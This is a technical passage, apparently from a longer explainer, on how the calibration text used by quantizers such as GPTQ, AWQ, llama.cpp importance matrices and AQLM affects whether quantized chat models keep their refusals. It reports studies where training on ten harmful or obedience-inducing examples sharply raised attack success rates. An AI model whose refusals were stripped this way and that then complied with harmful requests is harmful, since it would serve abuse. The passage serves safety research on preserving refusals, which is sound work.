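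Δ₁² + Δ₂² + 2c × Δ₁ × Δ₂

which comes to 0.28 with the second weight rounded up and 0.48 with it rounded down.

If c is zero, the correction is zero and GPTQ rounds each weight to its nearest value. The same happens across a whole layer when the Hessian is diagonal, because every entry of H_done,rest is then zero. Calibration text therefore affects the rounding through correlations between inputs. The size of an input changes how strongly a given correlation acts, but produces no correction by itself.

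Real layers have enough correlation for the corrections to matter a lot. Frantar and colleagues calibrated on C4 and measured perplexity on WikiText. OPT-175B scored 8.34 at 16 bits, 10.54 after plain rounding to 4 bits and 8.37 after 4-bit GPTQ. At 3 bits, plain rounding made the model unusable, with a perplexity of about 7,300, while GPTQ reached 8.68.

GPTQ does not always find the best possible rounding for its calibration set. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) and *The Lattice Geometry of Neural Network Quantization* (2025) both prove that it is equivalent to Babai's nearest plane algorithm, a 1986 method that finds a nearby point in a regular grid but not necessarily the nearest one. *QuIP#* (2024) cites a proof that this kind of rounding is the best available among methods that go column by column and correct in proportion to earlier errors. A better set of rounded weights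 may still exist. Adding refusal pairs therefore changes the quantity that GPTQ approximately minimises, but the error on refusals need not fall in every layer.

### Damping, silent inputs and opening tokens

Several settings, including damping, affect how much the calibration text can shape the weights. GPTQ has to invert H, which can fail numerically, so it first adds a small constant to every diagonal entry. Frantar and colleagues always use 1% of the average diagonal value. This damping hardly affects large inputs but weakens the corrections between small ones.

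In the two-weight example, suppose both inputs have a variance of only 0.005, while the average input in the layer has a variance of 1. With damping of 1%, the damping constant is 0.01, so the correction shrinks to a third and the second weight moves from 0.40 to only 0.467. It then rounds down, and would round up only if the correlation were above 0.75, compared with 0.25 without damping. With damping of 0.1%, the second weight would reach 0.567 and round up. vLLM's *llmcompressor.modifiers.gptq*, the documentation for llm-compressor's GPTQ code, gives a default of 1% for the quantization function but uses 0.1% in a sample recipe. If the activations specific to refusal lie in directions where inputs are small, this setting could matter as much as the token share.

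The code also sets a weight to zero if its input was exactly zero on every calibration token. This doesn't change the layer's output on the calibration text. But if the input becomes active only when the model handles harmful requests, calibrating on web text would delete a weight that refusal depends on. Including a single refusal pair in the calibration data could prevent this. This is probably rare because it requires exact zeros, although Frantar and colleagues found that many units in the early layers of OPT-66B were dead.

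If the inversion fails despite damping, llm-compressor falls back to a diagonal Hessian, and that layer gets plain rounding regardless of the calibration text. The library's warning lists stronger damping, more calibration samples or shuffling the set as possible fixes. By default, the library also sorts columns by the size of their inputs before rounding, so the text affects the order in which weights are rounded. Weights rounded early get little correction, and few or no weights remain to compensate for the errors of those rounded last.

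Many models place a special token at the start of each sequence, so a calibration set of a given size contains more of these tokens when it consists of short refusal pairs. Their activations are often far larger than those of ordinary tokens, so they contribute heavily to H. A set of 262,144 tokens contains 128 of them if every sequence is 2,048 tokens long, but about 2,600 if every sequence is a 100-token refusal pair. The release notes of GPT-QModel (formerly written GPTQModel) describe an option to leave these tokens out of the calibration statistics. Someone who compares refusal pairs with web text should use the same setting for both, or the results may partly reflect sequence length.

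### Later layers see a partly quantized model

GPTQ records activations from the original model only in the first block of layers. After quantizing a block, it runs the calibration text through the quantized block and uses the outputs as inputs for the next one. Frantar and colleagues found that this brought noticeable improvements with negligible extra computation, because GPTQ fits each block to the inputs it will receive in the quantized model.

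Corrections in later layers do not undo the errors of earlier ones, however. Let x be a layer's input in the original model and x̃ its input in the partly quantized copy. The difference between the original layer's output and the copy's output is

Wx − Ŵx̃ = (W − Ŵ)x̃ − W(x̃ − x)

GPTQ reduces the term (W − Ŵ)x̃. The other term, W(x̃ − x), is the drift from earlier blocks, and it does not depend on how GPTQ rounds the current layer. If earlier blocks have moved a harmful request away from the activations that lead to refusal, the model might still comply even if a later layer has no reconstruction error, because that layer would process the displaced activations just as the original layer would. Refusal pairs can help by reducing the error each block adds, which keeps the drift small.

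### Mixing refusals into the Hessian

Because H is an average over tokens, a calibration set with a token share λ of refusal pairs has the Hessian

H = (1 − λ) × H_generic + λ × H_refusal

where H_generic and H_refusal are the averages for each kind of text. If the two are the same, adding refusal pairs changes nothing. They have an effect only if inputs are correlated differently, or differ in size, when the model processes refusals.

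This formula also shows which changes a given share can bring about. Take two ways of rounding a row, one better on generic text and the other better on refusals. The one that is better on refusals has the lower total error only if

gain on refusals > (1 − λ) / λ × loss on generic text

If λ is 25%, the gain must be more than 3 times the loss. If λ is 4.9%, the share that 128 short refusal pairs made up in the earlier example, the gain must be more than about 19 times the loss.

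The two-weight example can be extended to mixed text. Suppose, again as a constructed case, that the correlation between the two inputs is +0.5 on generic text and −0.5 on refusals. The mixed correlation is then 0.5 − λ. After GPTQ rounds the first weight down, the second becomes

0.4 + 0.4 × (0.5 − λ) = 0.6 − 0.4λ

It rounds up as long as this is above 0.5, which means until λ passes 0.25.

| Second weight rounds to | Error on generic text | Error on refusals |
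|---|---|---|
| 1 (λ below 0.25) | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| 0 (λ above 0.25) | 0.48 | 0.16 |

At the switch, the generic error rises by 0.20 and the refusal error falls by 0.60, which is the ratio of 3 that the inequality requires. The rounding changes only at the threshold, so a refusal share of 24% gives the same rounded weights as 0%, and 26% gives the same as 100%. In this example, the rounding that suits refusals is the same as plain rounding. At a share of 50%, the two correlations cancel, the Hessian is diagonal, and GPTQ makes no correction.

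The threshold depends on how close the second weight is to a tie. If it were 0.32 instead of 0.40, it would switch at a share of 5%, and if it were 0.60, at 75%. A real layer has weights at every distance from a tie, so the overall effect of λ is gradual. To estimate it, keep the first weight at 0.4 and let the second be anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. The average errors are then

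generic error = 0.203 + 0.16 × λ²

refusal error = 0.203 + 0.16 × (1 − λ)²

| Token share of refusals (λ) | Average error on generic text | Average error on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.203 | 0.363 |
| 4.9% | 0.204 | 0.348 |
| 25% | 0.213 | 0.293 |
| 50% | 0.243 | 0.243 |
| 100% | 0.363 | 0.203 |

The best theoretical argument for adding a few refusals is that, when their share λ is near zero, the added error on generic text grows with the square of λ, while the reduction in refusal error grows roughly in proportion to λ. A share of 4.9% raises the generic error by 0.2% and lowers the refusal error by 4%, which is less than a tenth of the reduction that calibrating on refusals alone would achieve.

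The example deliberately gives refusals the opposite correlation, and real differences are probably smaller for most pairs of inputs. Larger activations would work in the other direction. If refusal text has k times the variance of generic text, a token share of λ acts like a share of

λk / (1 − λ + λk)

If 4.9% of the tokens had four times the variance of the rest, they would count as much as 17% of the tokens normally would. The relevant test is therefore to compare H_refusal with H_generic layer by layer in a real chat model, which would take far less compute than quantizing and testing many copies.

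### The reply is an input

GPTQ runs each calibration request and its reply through the model as one piece of text and records the inputs to each layer. It then tries to reproduce the outputs that the original weights give on those inputs. Training on the same conversation would instead use the reply as a label, changing the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce it. For GPTQ, the concern that harmful replies in the calibration set are dangerous and the belief that the replies must be good refusals both confuse calibration with training.

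The original weights themselves always have a reconstruction error of zero, whatever the text contains. If the ladder were fine enough, GPTQ would return the original model after calibration on refusals, on harmful replies or on random characters. Training on harmful replies has no such property, because weights that make those replies more likely score better than the original ones. A harmful reply in the set therefore does not teach the model to comply. The llm-compressor code makes the same point in practice. Its calibration function receives both the input and the output of each layer, and vLLM documents the output as unused. Williams and Aletras likewise describe calibration examples as unlabeled. (The reply can act as a label in methods that train on their calibration set.)

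The choice of reply still affects which activations enter H. A harmful request in the chat template supplies the activations from which the model predicts the first word of its reply, even with no reply attached. A refusal adds activations from a model that has begun to decline, while a harmful reply adds activations from a model that has begun to comply. Kaya's forced-start test put the unquantized model in the latter situation, and it often turned back to a refusal. Calibrating on harmful replies might help a quantized copy return to refusing as often as the original does, but this is an untested inference from the mathematics.

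Experiments on social bias support the distinction. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and an unbiased model would prefer the stereotyped one 50% of the time. *Fair-GPTQ* (2025) used these sentences to calibrate 4-bit copies of Mistral-7B-Instruct. The copy made with ordinary GPTQ preferred the stereotyped sentence in 62.4% of pairs, compared with 56.8% for a copy made with an objective modified to reduce bias. Both methods used the same calibration data, so the improvement came from the objective. Ordinary GPTQ's objective does not favor biased or unbiased outputs, whichever kind of example the calibration set contains.

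### Experiments with mixed calibration text

The closest experiment to varying the share of refusals in GPTQ's calibration data concerns declining to answer unanswerable questions rather than harmful requests. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 4-bit copies of eight models, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, preserved the original models' judgement of whether a question can be answered from a given passage. The questions came from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text.

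The calibration set mixed general text with questions on which the original model was nearly undecided, each paired with the model's own preferred answer. The proportions varied, but the set always had 128 examples. The table gives the share of test questions on which the quantized copy made the same decision as the original, and how much the proportion it judged answerable changed.

| Calibration set | Same decision as the original | Shift in proportion judged answerable (points) |
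|---|---|---|
| WikiText only | 74.5% | 22.7 |
| Random question-answering text | 82.7% | 13.5 |
| Mixture, 0% borderline | 81.0% | 16.0 |
| Mixture, 50% borderline | 81.4% | 16.0 |
| Mixture, 75% borderline | 85.0% | 10.0 |
| Mixture, 100% borderline | 80.8% | 16.6 |

Calibration text substantially changed the decisions of GPTQ copies. Most of the improvement over WikiText came from using question-answering text of any kind, and carefully chosen borderline examples added at most another 2.3 points. Agreement with the original was nearly the same with 0%, 50% and 100% borderline examples, and noticeably higher only at 75%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to general text stabilising the calibration set, but chance may also have contributed to the peak. The copies also lost agreement on six multiple-choice tests where every question has an answer. The 75% mixture agreed with the original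 on 81.8% of these questions and the 50% mixture on 83.2%.

If the result carries over to refusals, the first step would be to put the calibration text into the chat format that the model sees in use, and only then to adjust the share of refusals. But the models in the experiment chose between two fixed options, whereas a refusal is a written reply. Yang and colleagues also selected examples by how undecided the model was, and typical refusal pairs contain blatantly harmful requests, on which a chat model is not undecided at all. They measured shares by number of examples, so the token shares may have been different.

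Yang and colleagues argue generally that the best mixture matches the mix of cases the user wants to preserve. They present this as a design principle that does not predict the best ratio for a particular quantizer. The principle also leaves open what to match for refusals, because harmful requests may be a tiny fraction of a chat service's traffic but may matter to the operator far more than their number suggests.

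In *Calibrating Beyond English*, Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026) also tested mixed text, in this case mixtures of languages. They quantized Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GPTQ after calibrating it on English, on other single languages, or on mixtures, always with the same number of tokens. On Global MMLU, a multilingual knowledge test, accuracy averaged over five languages was 48.9% with English calibration text, 44.3% with Swahili and 50.5% with a mixture of 112 languages. The standard error of each figure is about 1.1 points, so the loss with Swahili is probably real, but the gain from the mixture may not be. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Swahili calibration gave the best average, 46.2%.

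These results suggest that a GPTQ calibration set made entirely of one unusual kind of text, as a set of only refusal pairs would be, can harm abilities that the text does not exercise. A mixture seems safer. The failures seem to have occurred because the Hessian from Swahili text misrepresented the correlations in other languages, so GPTQ corrected the weights in the wrong direction. Chimoto and colleagues instead attribute the failures to calibration text whose activations cover too narrow a range, so that more extreme values get clipped when the model is used. This seems less likely because their quantized models keep activations at 16 bits, and GPTQ does not clip them.

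### Why a smaller layer error may not preserve refusals

Even if refusal pairs reduce the reconstruction error on refusals, the copy may not refuse more reliably. The error measures only the size of the difference in a layer's output and takes no account of its effect on the reply. Reversing the sign of every rounding error in a layer leaves its reconstruction error unchanged on any given inputs, because

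‖−EX‖² = ‖EX‖²

But the real error made Qwen2.5-3B continue harmful replies more often, and Kaya's mirrored error did not. GPTQ could not produce the mirrored weights, since they do not lie on the ladder. The example still shows that two copies with equal layer errors can differ in refusals, and no choice of calibration text would make the safer one score better on the objective.

The error also weights all directions in a layer's output equally. Suppose a layer has 4,096 outputs and the error is spread evenly over all directions. The refusal direction then accounts for 1/4,096 of the squared error, or about 0.02%. Doubling the error along that direction would quadruple its squared value but raise the total by only 0.07%, which a slight improvement elsewhere would outweigh. Refusal pairs do not solve this problem, because they change how much each input counts but not how much each output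 direction counts.

The tokens that decide a refusal also have little weight in the sum. In the earlier calculation, the first five tokens of each reply made up 0.24% of the calibration set. If their correlations differed from those in the rest of the text, a rounding that suited them would have to reduce error on them by about 400 times as much per token as it added elsewhere. In the averaged two-weight example, a share of 0.24% lowers their error by just 0.2%. The effect could be larger if the whole refusal has similar correlations or if the decisive tokens have unusually large activations. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* describes the safety signal in aligned models as sparse and concentrated where the fine-tuned model's predictions diverge from the base model's, but GPTQ's objective gives those places no extra weight.

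Quantization errors matter most where the original model is close to changing its answer. Yang and colleagues prove that a quantized model keeps the original's choice among fixed options if quantization changes no option's score by more than half the margin between the top two. GPTQ's reconstruction error does not measure this margin, so GPTQ may correct errors on refusals that were never at risk. This is a reason to calibrate on requests that the original model only narrowly refuses, though they would help only if their activations also differ from those of ordinary refusals.

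## How calibration text shapes the weights in AWQ and importance-matrix methods

AWQ and llama.cpp's importance matrix use far less information from the calibration text than GPTQ does. GPTQ records how every pair of a layer's inputs varies together, while AWQ and the importance matrix start from one number per input channel (one input of a layer and the column of weights that multiplies it). That number measures how large the input usually is, so refusal pairs can influence these methods mainly by changing the measured size of each channel's input.

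### How AWQ chooses its scales

Lin and colleagues designed AWQ after observing that protecting only 1% of the weights, those that multiply the largest inputs, greatly reduces the error. AWQ protects a channel by multiplying its column of weights by a channel scale, g, before rounding and dividing by g afterwards. The rounding error is then at most half a quantization step divided by g. AWQ folds the division into the preceding layer, so it adds no computation when the model runs.

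Scaling has a cost, because all the weights in a group share one ladder. If a scaled-up weight becomes the largest in its group, the ladder has to stretch and every other weight in the group gets coarser steps. AWQ looks for a compromise in five steps:

1. Run the calibration text through the model and calculate mⱼ, the average absolute value of each input channel j.
2. Pick an exponent α between 0 and 1 and set every channel scale to gⱼ = mⱼ^α.
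3. Scale, round and unscale the weights, and measure how much the output changes on the calibration text.
4. Repeat this for 20 values of α and keep the one with the smallest error.
5. In each group of weights, try cutting off the largest values and keep the limit that gives the smallest output error.

An exponent of 0 makes every channel scale 1, which is plain rounding, and an exponent of 1 makes the scales proportional to the inputs. Some later versions of AWQ also use the average size of the weights in each column, which does not depend on any text. AMD's *Introduction to AWQ Algorithm*, a guide to the company's Quark toolkit, describes the search for scales as a loop over the model's blocks that finds the best scale for each block and then applies it. Clipping, the fifth step, makes a few large weights less accurate so that the rest of the group can be rounded more finely.

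### How few numbers the text sets

Weight matrices that receive the same input share one set of channel scales and one exponent. The number of distinct channels in Llama-2-13B-chat can be calculated from counts that a user published in the discussion of *imatrix* (EAddario, 2025), a proposed change to llama.cpp. The model has 40 blocks with seven weight matrices each. Six of the seven have 5,120 input channels and one has 13,824. Counting shared inputs once gives 29,184 distinct channels per block and about 1.17 million in the model.

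| Method | What the calibration text sets in Llama-2-13B | How many numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | Nothing | 0 |
| Importance matrix | One score per channel | 1.17 million |
| AWQ | One average per channel | 1.17 million |
| AWQ | One exponent per set of matrices with a shared input | 160 |
| AWQ | One clipping limit per group of 128 weights | Up to 99 million |
| GPTQ | Distinct entries of the Hessians | 5.4 billion |

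These numbers control the rounding of 12.7 billion weights. AWQ has many clipping limits, but it picks each from a short list of candidates, and each only determines how much of the largest weights in one group to cut off. The exponents have the broadest effect. If a channel is nine times as active as a typical one, raising α by one grid step, from 0.50 to 0.55, increases its scale by 12% relative to the typical channel. A small change in the calibration text that led AWQ to choose a different exponent would alter many channel scales at once.

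### What a 5% share of refusals does to one channel

With a token share λ of refusal pairs, the average for a channel becomes

m = (1 − λ) × m_generic + λ × m_refusal

The table shows how a channel's scale depends on how active the channel is in refusals, assuming an average size of 1 on generic text, an exponent of 0.5 and a refusal share of 5%.

| Average size in refusals | Average over the mixed set | Channel scale |
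|---|---|---|
| 0 (silent) | 0.95 | 0.975 |
| 1 (no difference) | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 1.049 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 1.204 |

A channel that is three times as active in refusals gets a 4.9% larger scale, which lowers the limit on its rounding error by 4.7%. Scales normally differ much more than this between channels. In one layer of Llama-2-13B-chat, the most active channel was about nine times the typical size, which at this exponent gives it about three times the scale.

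The small change in scale still alters individual roundings. In the ladder from the first section, with steps of 0.05, the weight 0.137 becomes 0.15 without scaling. With a channel scale of 1.049 it becomes 0.143, and its error falls from +0.013 to +0.006. The weight 0.22 rounds down to 0.20 without scaling. With scaling it becomes 0.231, rounds up to 0.25 and ends up at 0.238, so its error changes from −0.020 to +0.018, which is almost the same size but opposite in sign. Among weights about four steps from zero, like this one, roughly one in five rounds to a different step because of the scaling.

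Adding refusal pairs to an AWQ calibration set may therefore mostly replace one random set of rounding errors with another, with a slight improvement in the channels that refusals use most. If a single AWQ copy refuses more after this change, that is weak evidence that the refusal pairs were responsible, since Kaya's artificial errors moved individual copies of Llama-3.2-3B by several points.

Chimoto and colleagues calibrated AWQ on several languages and plotted the peak activation of each channel in the last block of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The same channels had the highest peaks in every language, and only the heights changed. They say this is why AWQ's perplexity varied much less with the calibration language than GPTQ's. If changing the language doesn't change which channels matter most, including a small share of refusals probably won't either.

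### Why channel scales miss a direction

The refusal direction combines many channels, but AWQ can only adjust the accuracy of individual channels. Suppose a layer has 4,096 input channels that vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and refusals shift the activations by 8 along a direction spread evenly over all of them. Refusals and generic text are then eight standard deviations apart along that direction and hardly overlap, but the shift in each channel is only 8 / √4,096 = 0.125.

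Such a small shift raises a channel's average absolute value by 0.8%, or by 0.04% if refusals make up 5% of the tokens. Every channel rises by the same factor, and multiplying all the channel scales by one number doesn't change the rounding, because the quantization grid stretches along with the weights. In this example, even refusal pairs that differ greatly from the rest of the text would not change AWQ's relative channel scales.

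The difference does appear in GPTQ's Hessian. Each off-diagonal entry changes by only 0.05 × 0.125² = 0.0008, but all 8.4 million change in a consistent pattern that raises the average squared input along the refusal direction from 1 to 1 + 0.05 × 64 = 4.2. Errors along that direction therefore count about four times as much as before.

AWQ uses the actual outputs to choose the exponent and the clipping limits, so the signs of inputs and the correlations between them have some influence. However, the exponent search only picks one of 20 values for all channels together, and no exponent singles out a combination of channels.

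The result would be different if refusal depended on a few channels. If the same shift of 8 fell on only 16 channels, each would move by 2, and its average size in refusals would be about 2.5 times its size in generic text. With 5% refusals in the calibration text, the scale of those 16 channels would rise by 3.8%. How concentrated refusal is probably varies between models and layers. Either way, protecting individual neurons may not be enough, since the error in refusal-related neurons did not predict which of Kadadekar's copies lost their refusals.

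### The importance matrix in llama.cpp

The ordinary 4-bit formats of llama.cpp, such as Q4_K_M, need no calibration text. Qwen presents methods that use it as an option for users who still find the quantization error too high. These users can apply scales computed by AWQ, or calculate an importance matrix and pass it to the quantizer.

The importance matrix rests on a simplification of the output error. If δⱼ is the rounding error of the weight in channel j and xⱼ is the input, the squared output error of one row, averaged over the calibration tokens, is

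Σ mean(xⱼ²) × δⱼ² + Σ mean(xᵢxⱼ) × δᵢ × δⱼ

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different channels. When the inputs are only weakly correlated, the second sum is small, and llama.cpp leaves it out. What remains is a list of mean squared inputs, which is the diagonal of GPTQ's Hessian. Despite the name, then, an importance matrix holds one list of scores for each weight matrix. In the discussion of EAddario's proposal, a llama.cpp developer, compilade, confirmed that the files keep only these per-channel sums and a count. The weights themselves enter the calculation later, when the quantizer runs, and how they do so depends on the format.

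GPTQ would reduce to plain rounding if it had only this diagonal, but the llama.cpp quantizer uses the scores to choose which values the weights can be rounded to. In Q4_K_M, each block of 32 weights has its own set of allowed values. The quantizer tries several sets, keeps the one with the lowest weighted error, and rounds each weight to the nearest value in it.

For example, the quantizer has to choose a step size of 0.05 or 0.056 for three weights from one block.

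| Weight | Error with steps of 0.05 | Error with steps of 0.056 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 | −0.002 |
| 0.22 | −0.020 | +0.004 |
| 0.137 | +0.013 | −0.025 |

If all three channels have the same score, steps of 0.05 give the lower total error. Steps of 0.056 become better once the middle channel's score is 1.2 times that of the others. If the scores are equal on generic text and refusals make the middle channel three times as active, its score is (1 − λ) + 9λ, where λ is the refusals' share of the tokens. This passes 1.2 when λ is about 2.5%. The change to steps of 0.056 reduces the error on the weight of 0.22 to a fifth but nearly doubles the error on the weight of 0.137.

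Because the scores use squared activations, a channel that is much more active in refusals counts for more than it does in AWQ. If refusals make up 5% of the calibration text, a channel that is ten times as active in them has its importance score multiplied by almost six, while its AWQ average rises by 45%. The importance matrix could respond to a small number of refusals, provided that some channels are far more active in them. Like AWQ, it responds weakly to a direction spread over many channels. In the example with 4,096 channels, every score rises by the same 0.08%, which leaves the choice of ladder unchanged.

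Channels that are inactive on the calibration text are less of a problem here than in GPTQ. In several attention layers of Llama-2-13B-chat, one channel out of 5,120 was almost inactive on WikiText. GPTQ would set the weights of a completely inactive channel to zero. With an importance matrix, the quantizer ignores errors in those weights when it chooses the set of allowed values, but it still rounds each weight to the nearest one.

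The scores might also influence which parts of the model get more bits. EAddario tested this on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, giving extra precision to half of the weight matrices. For Q4_K_M, the copy's predictions diverged less from the original's when the extra bits went to the matrices with the highest total scores (0.054) than when they went to those with the lowest (0.065). Developers in the same discussion objected that the scores are hard to compare between matrices, partly because activations grow from layer to layer. If bits were allocated this way, refusal pairs could change the ladders and, if they changed the matrices' ranking by total score, the allocation too.

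### Building an importance matrix from refusals

According to its documentation, llama.cpp by default collects no scores for the output layer, which turns the last activations into token probabilities, because using scores there usually makes the quantized copy worse. Refusal pairs therefore do not affect how that layer is rounded.

The tool also runs the text through the model in chunks. The published run on Llama-2-13B-chat used 655 chunks of 512 tokens, or 335,360 tokens. If a file contains 100-token refusal pairs back to back, chunk boundaries would cut about one pair in five, and most of the others would follow unrelated conversations. Padding or grouping the pairs so that each chunk starts with a new request would avoid cutting them, but later pairs in a chunk would still have earlier ones as context.

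However, the file format lets people run experiments with little compute. According to its documentation, llama.cpp can combine several importance files into one, so someone could compute one file from web text and another from refusal pairs, then merge them without running the web text again. Comparing the scores in the two files channel by channel would show in advance whether refusals can make a difference. If the ratio between the scores is nearly the same for all the channels in a block of weights, adding refusals cannot change that block's quantization levels much. The comparison cannot reveal changes in the signs of the inputs, because the scores are computed from squared inputs.

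The documentation discusses the quality of the quantized model in general terms and does not mention refusals. No published experiment appears to compare refusals across models quantized with importance matrices made from different texts. Kadadekar's audit showed that Q4_K_M can preserve refusals, but not whether calibration text helps.

### Does AWQ use a calibration set?

AWQ and GPTQ both run sample text through the model. Chimoto and colleagues, for example, calibrated AWQ on 512 examples of 512 tokens each, or 262,144 tokens in total, the same number as in the conventional set. Some of the safety literature nevertheless describes AWQ as a method that needs no data. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to repair safety after quantization, lists four quantizers and marks AWQ as the only one without a "quantization-assisting dataset". It also describes earlier safety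 studies of GPTQ and AWQ as work on methods free of calibration data.

The disagreement over whether AWQ needs a dataset seems to come from two uses of the word "calibration". AWQ only measures activations on its calibration text, whereas the other three methods that Chen and colleagues tested train the model on theirs. Their table labels AWQ as quantization "without fine-tuning", and it does not need a dataset for fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues may have added to the confusion by stressing that AWQ needs no backpropagation or reconstruction, which is easy to misread as needing no data. AutoAWQ may have added to it too, because it supplies a calibration text if the user does not name one.

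Chen and colleagues varied the safety of the dataset for the other three methods, but for AWQ they changed the sampling settings instead and entered the same attack success rate under all three datasets. The study therefore did not test whether harmful calibration text affects AWQ, and the identical rates are not evidence that it has no effect.

### What the mechanisms predict for refusal pairs

The following predictions are inferences from the way the methods work, not experimental results.

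Plain rounding doesn't use calibration text, so refusal pairs cannot affect the result, which makes it a useful control. Calibration text cannot be the cause of a loss of refusals under plain rounding, although a method that uses such text might still avoid the loss, as Kaya's AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B did.

If refusal pairs make up about 5% of AWQ's calibration text, they should have little systematic effect on refusals or general quality. Copies made with and without the pairs should differ about as much as two copies made from different samples of web text. A larger effect is possible if refusals strongly activate a few channels that generic text barely activates, or if they change which exponent AWQ chooses. Raising the share to 50% or more would move the channel averages further, but the scales would still act on whole channels.

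The importance matrix should respond more strongly than AWQ to channels that are extremely active in refusals, and as weakly as AWQ to other channels. Because it only changes the quantization levels, its main risk is making other weights in the same blocks less accurate.

Only GPTQ uses the full pattern of correlations, so it has the most room to improve on refusals and the most room to get worse on everything else. Kadadekar's audit gives some reason to doubt that this difference explains the refusal losses seen so far. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B lost slightly more refusals with AWQ than with GPTQ. If unsuitable calibration text were the main cause, GPTQ should have lost considerably more than AWQ, unless the text happened to suit it. The similar losses suggest a cause common to both sets of copies, such as the 4-bit format or the way the libraries applied it, and refusal pairs would not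 fix that.

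## Quantizers that train on their calibration set

GPTQ and AWQ compute their adjustments directly from the activations that the calibration text produces. Some other quantizers run gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks, on the calibration set. They start with provisional settings, measure the quantized copy's error on the text, and change the settings in many small steps to reduce that error.

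The effect of the calibration set's content depends on the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. If the loss compares the quantized copy with the original model, a refusal in the set is only an input, as in GPTQ. If the loss compares the copy's output with the replies in the set, the copy learns to produce those replies, so the set's content can matter far more.

### Copying the original or learning the replies

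In each training step, the quantizer runs a batch of calibration text through the copy, with rounding included, and computes the loss. It then calculates how a small change in each setting would alter the loss (the slope) and moves each setting slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Rounding has no useful slope, because the rounded value stays constant until the weight crosses to the next level, so these methods usually calculate slopes as if there were no rounding. One pass over the set is an epoch, and training on a small set can run for many epochs.

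The choice of loss matters a lot. Suppose the original model has a 0.99 probability of opening its reply to a harmful request with a refusal and a 0.01 probability of opening with compliance, and quantization has lowered the probability of refusal to 0.95. Under the usual next-token prediction loss, the negative gradient with respect to the refusal's logit equals the target probability minus the current one.

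| What the loss rewards | Push on the refusal opening | Probability at which the push ends |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the original model | 0.99 − 0.95 = +0.04 | 0.99 |
| Producing the set's reply, which is harmful | 0 − 0.95 = −0.95 | 0 |
| Producing the set's reply, which is a refusal | 1 − 0.95 = +0.05 | 1 |

A harmful reply pushes 19 times as hard as a refusal because the copy already refuses, so another refusal teaches it little. The refusal's push becomes large only where quantization has made the copy much less likely to refuse. If the copy's probability of refusing had fallen to 0.30, the push would be +0.70.

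Training on refusals also continues past the original model's level of 0.99. Because the trained settings affect every request, this could make the copy decline more harmless requests. Matching the original avoids that, but it can only preserve refusals that the original still makes.

### Ten examples with AQLM

Chen and colleagues measured what happens when such a method trains on harmful replies. One of the quantizers they tested was AQLM, which Egiazarian and colleagues introduced in 2024. It stores short groups of weights as sums of entries from learned tables. Chen and colleagues class it as post-training quantization with fine-tuning, and they ran it with three different sets:

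- a benign set of random conversations from UltraChat
- an indirectly harmful set of ten examples without toxic content, which train the model to act as an absolutely obedient assistant
- a harmful set of ten requests from AdvBench, each with a reply that complies

They also trained the unquantized models on the two harmful sets. The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench. Before any training or quantization, the rate was 0.3% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 9.2% for Gemma-7B-Instruct.

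| Model | Version | Benign set | Indirectly harmful set | Harmful set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 16-bit, trained | Not reported | 68.2% | 50.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 8-bit AQLM | 17.1% | 73.3% | 75.3% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4-bit AQLM | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 16-bit, trained | Not reported | 59.1% | 42.3% |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 8-bit AQLM | 23.7% | 60.4% | 53.8% |
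| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 4-bit AQLM | 25.3% | 69.9% | 55.4% |

Ten harmful examples raised the 16-bit Llama model's compliance rate from 0.3% to 50.0%, so most of the damage came from training on the replies. Quantizing to 4 bits with AQLM added 27 points. With 100 harmful examples, the 16-bit model and the AQLM copy complied almost equally often (80.3% and 81.9%), and the 4-bit Gemma copy complied less often than 16-bit Gemma (66.0% against 70.0%).

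Chen and colleagues do not describe the loss they used with AQLM, but their results fit one that rewards the model for producing the replies in the calibration set. An objective that only imitated the original model could hardly have produced these results, because the original refused nearly all of the same requests.

The benign column is harder to interpret. Without a 16-bit control, the results don't show how much of the rise from 0.3% to 18.5% came from compression and how much from training on ordinary conversations, which can also weaken refusals. The size of the benign set is also unclear. Chen and colleagues describe it as ten samples, but elsewhere they mention training for one epoch on UltraChat and name a version called Ultrachat_200k.

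The three columns also differ in training length and test prompt. Training lasted one epoch on the benign set, ten on the indirectly harmful set and five on the harmful set. Chen and colleagues tested the models trained on the indirectly harmful set with a system prompt that demanded absolute obedience, while the prompt for the other two only told the model to always carry out instructions. Part of the high rate in the middle column may therefore come from the test prompt.

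Some figures in the paper's text disagree with its tables. For 4-bit AQLM, the text gives 73.5% for Llama with indirectly harmful data, but the table has 75.5%. For Gemma, the text gives 23.5% with benign data and 67.3% with harmful data, but the table has 25.3% and 55.4%. The last difference matters for the conclusion about whether the two harmful sets did about equal damage to Gemma or differed by 14 points. An appendix table also has 55.4%, so that figure is more likely to be correct.

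AWQ's figures in the same comparison are not comparable with AQLM's because they come from varied sampling settings, which raise the attack success rate of any model. Under these settings, the 4-bit AWQ copy of Llama reached 42.4% and the original reached 25.1%, a difference of 17.3 points. In a separate comparison of bit widths, the figure for the same kind of copy is 17.4%.

### Why refusals need not do the reverse

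None of the three sets contained refusals. Ten harmful replies can destroy a model's refusals, but the example above shows why ten refusals need not protect them to a similar degree. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 99.7% of the requests before quantization. Harmful replies contradict that behaviour, so training on them pushes the model strongly at every step. Refusals match it, so they could only repair the damage from quantization. If they repaired all the damage in the benign column, the gain would be 18 points for Llama and 16 for Gemma, compared with the 77 and 46 points lost with harmful data.

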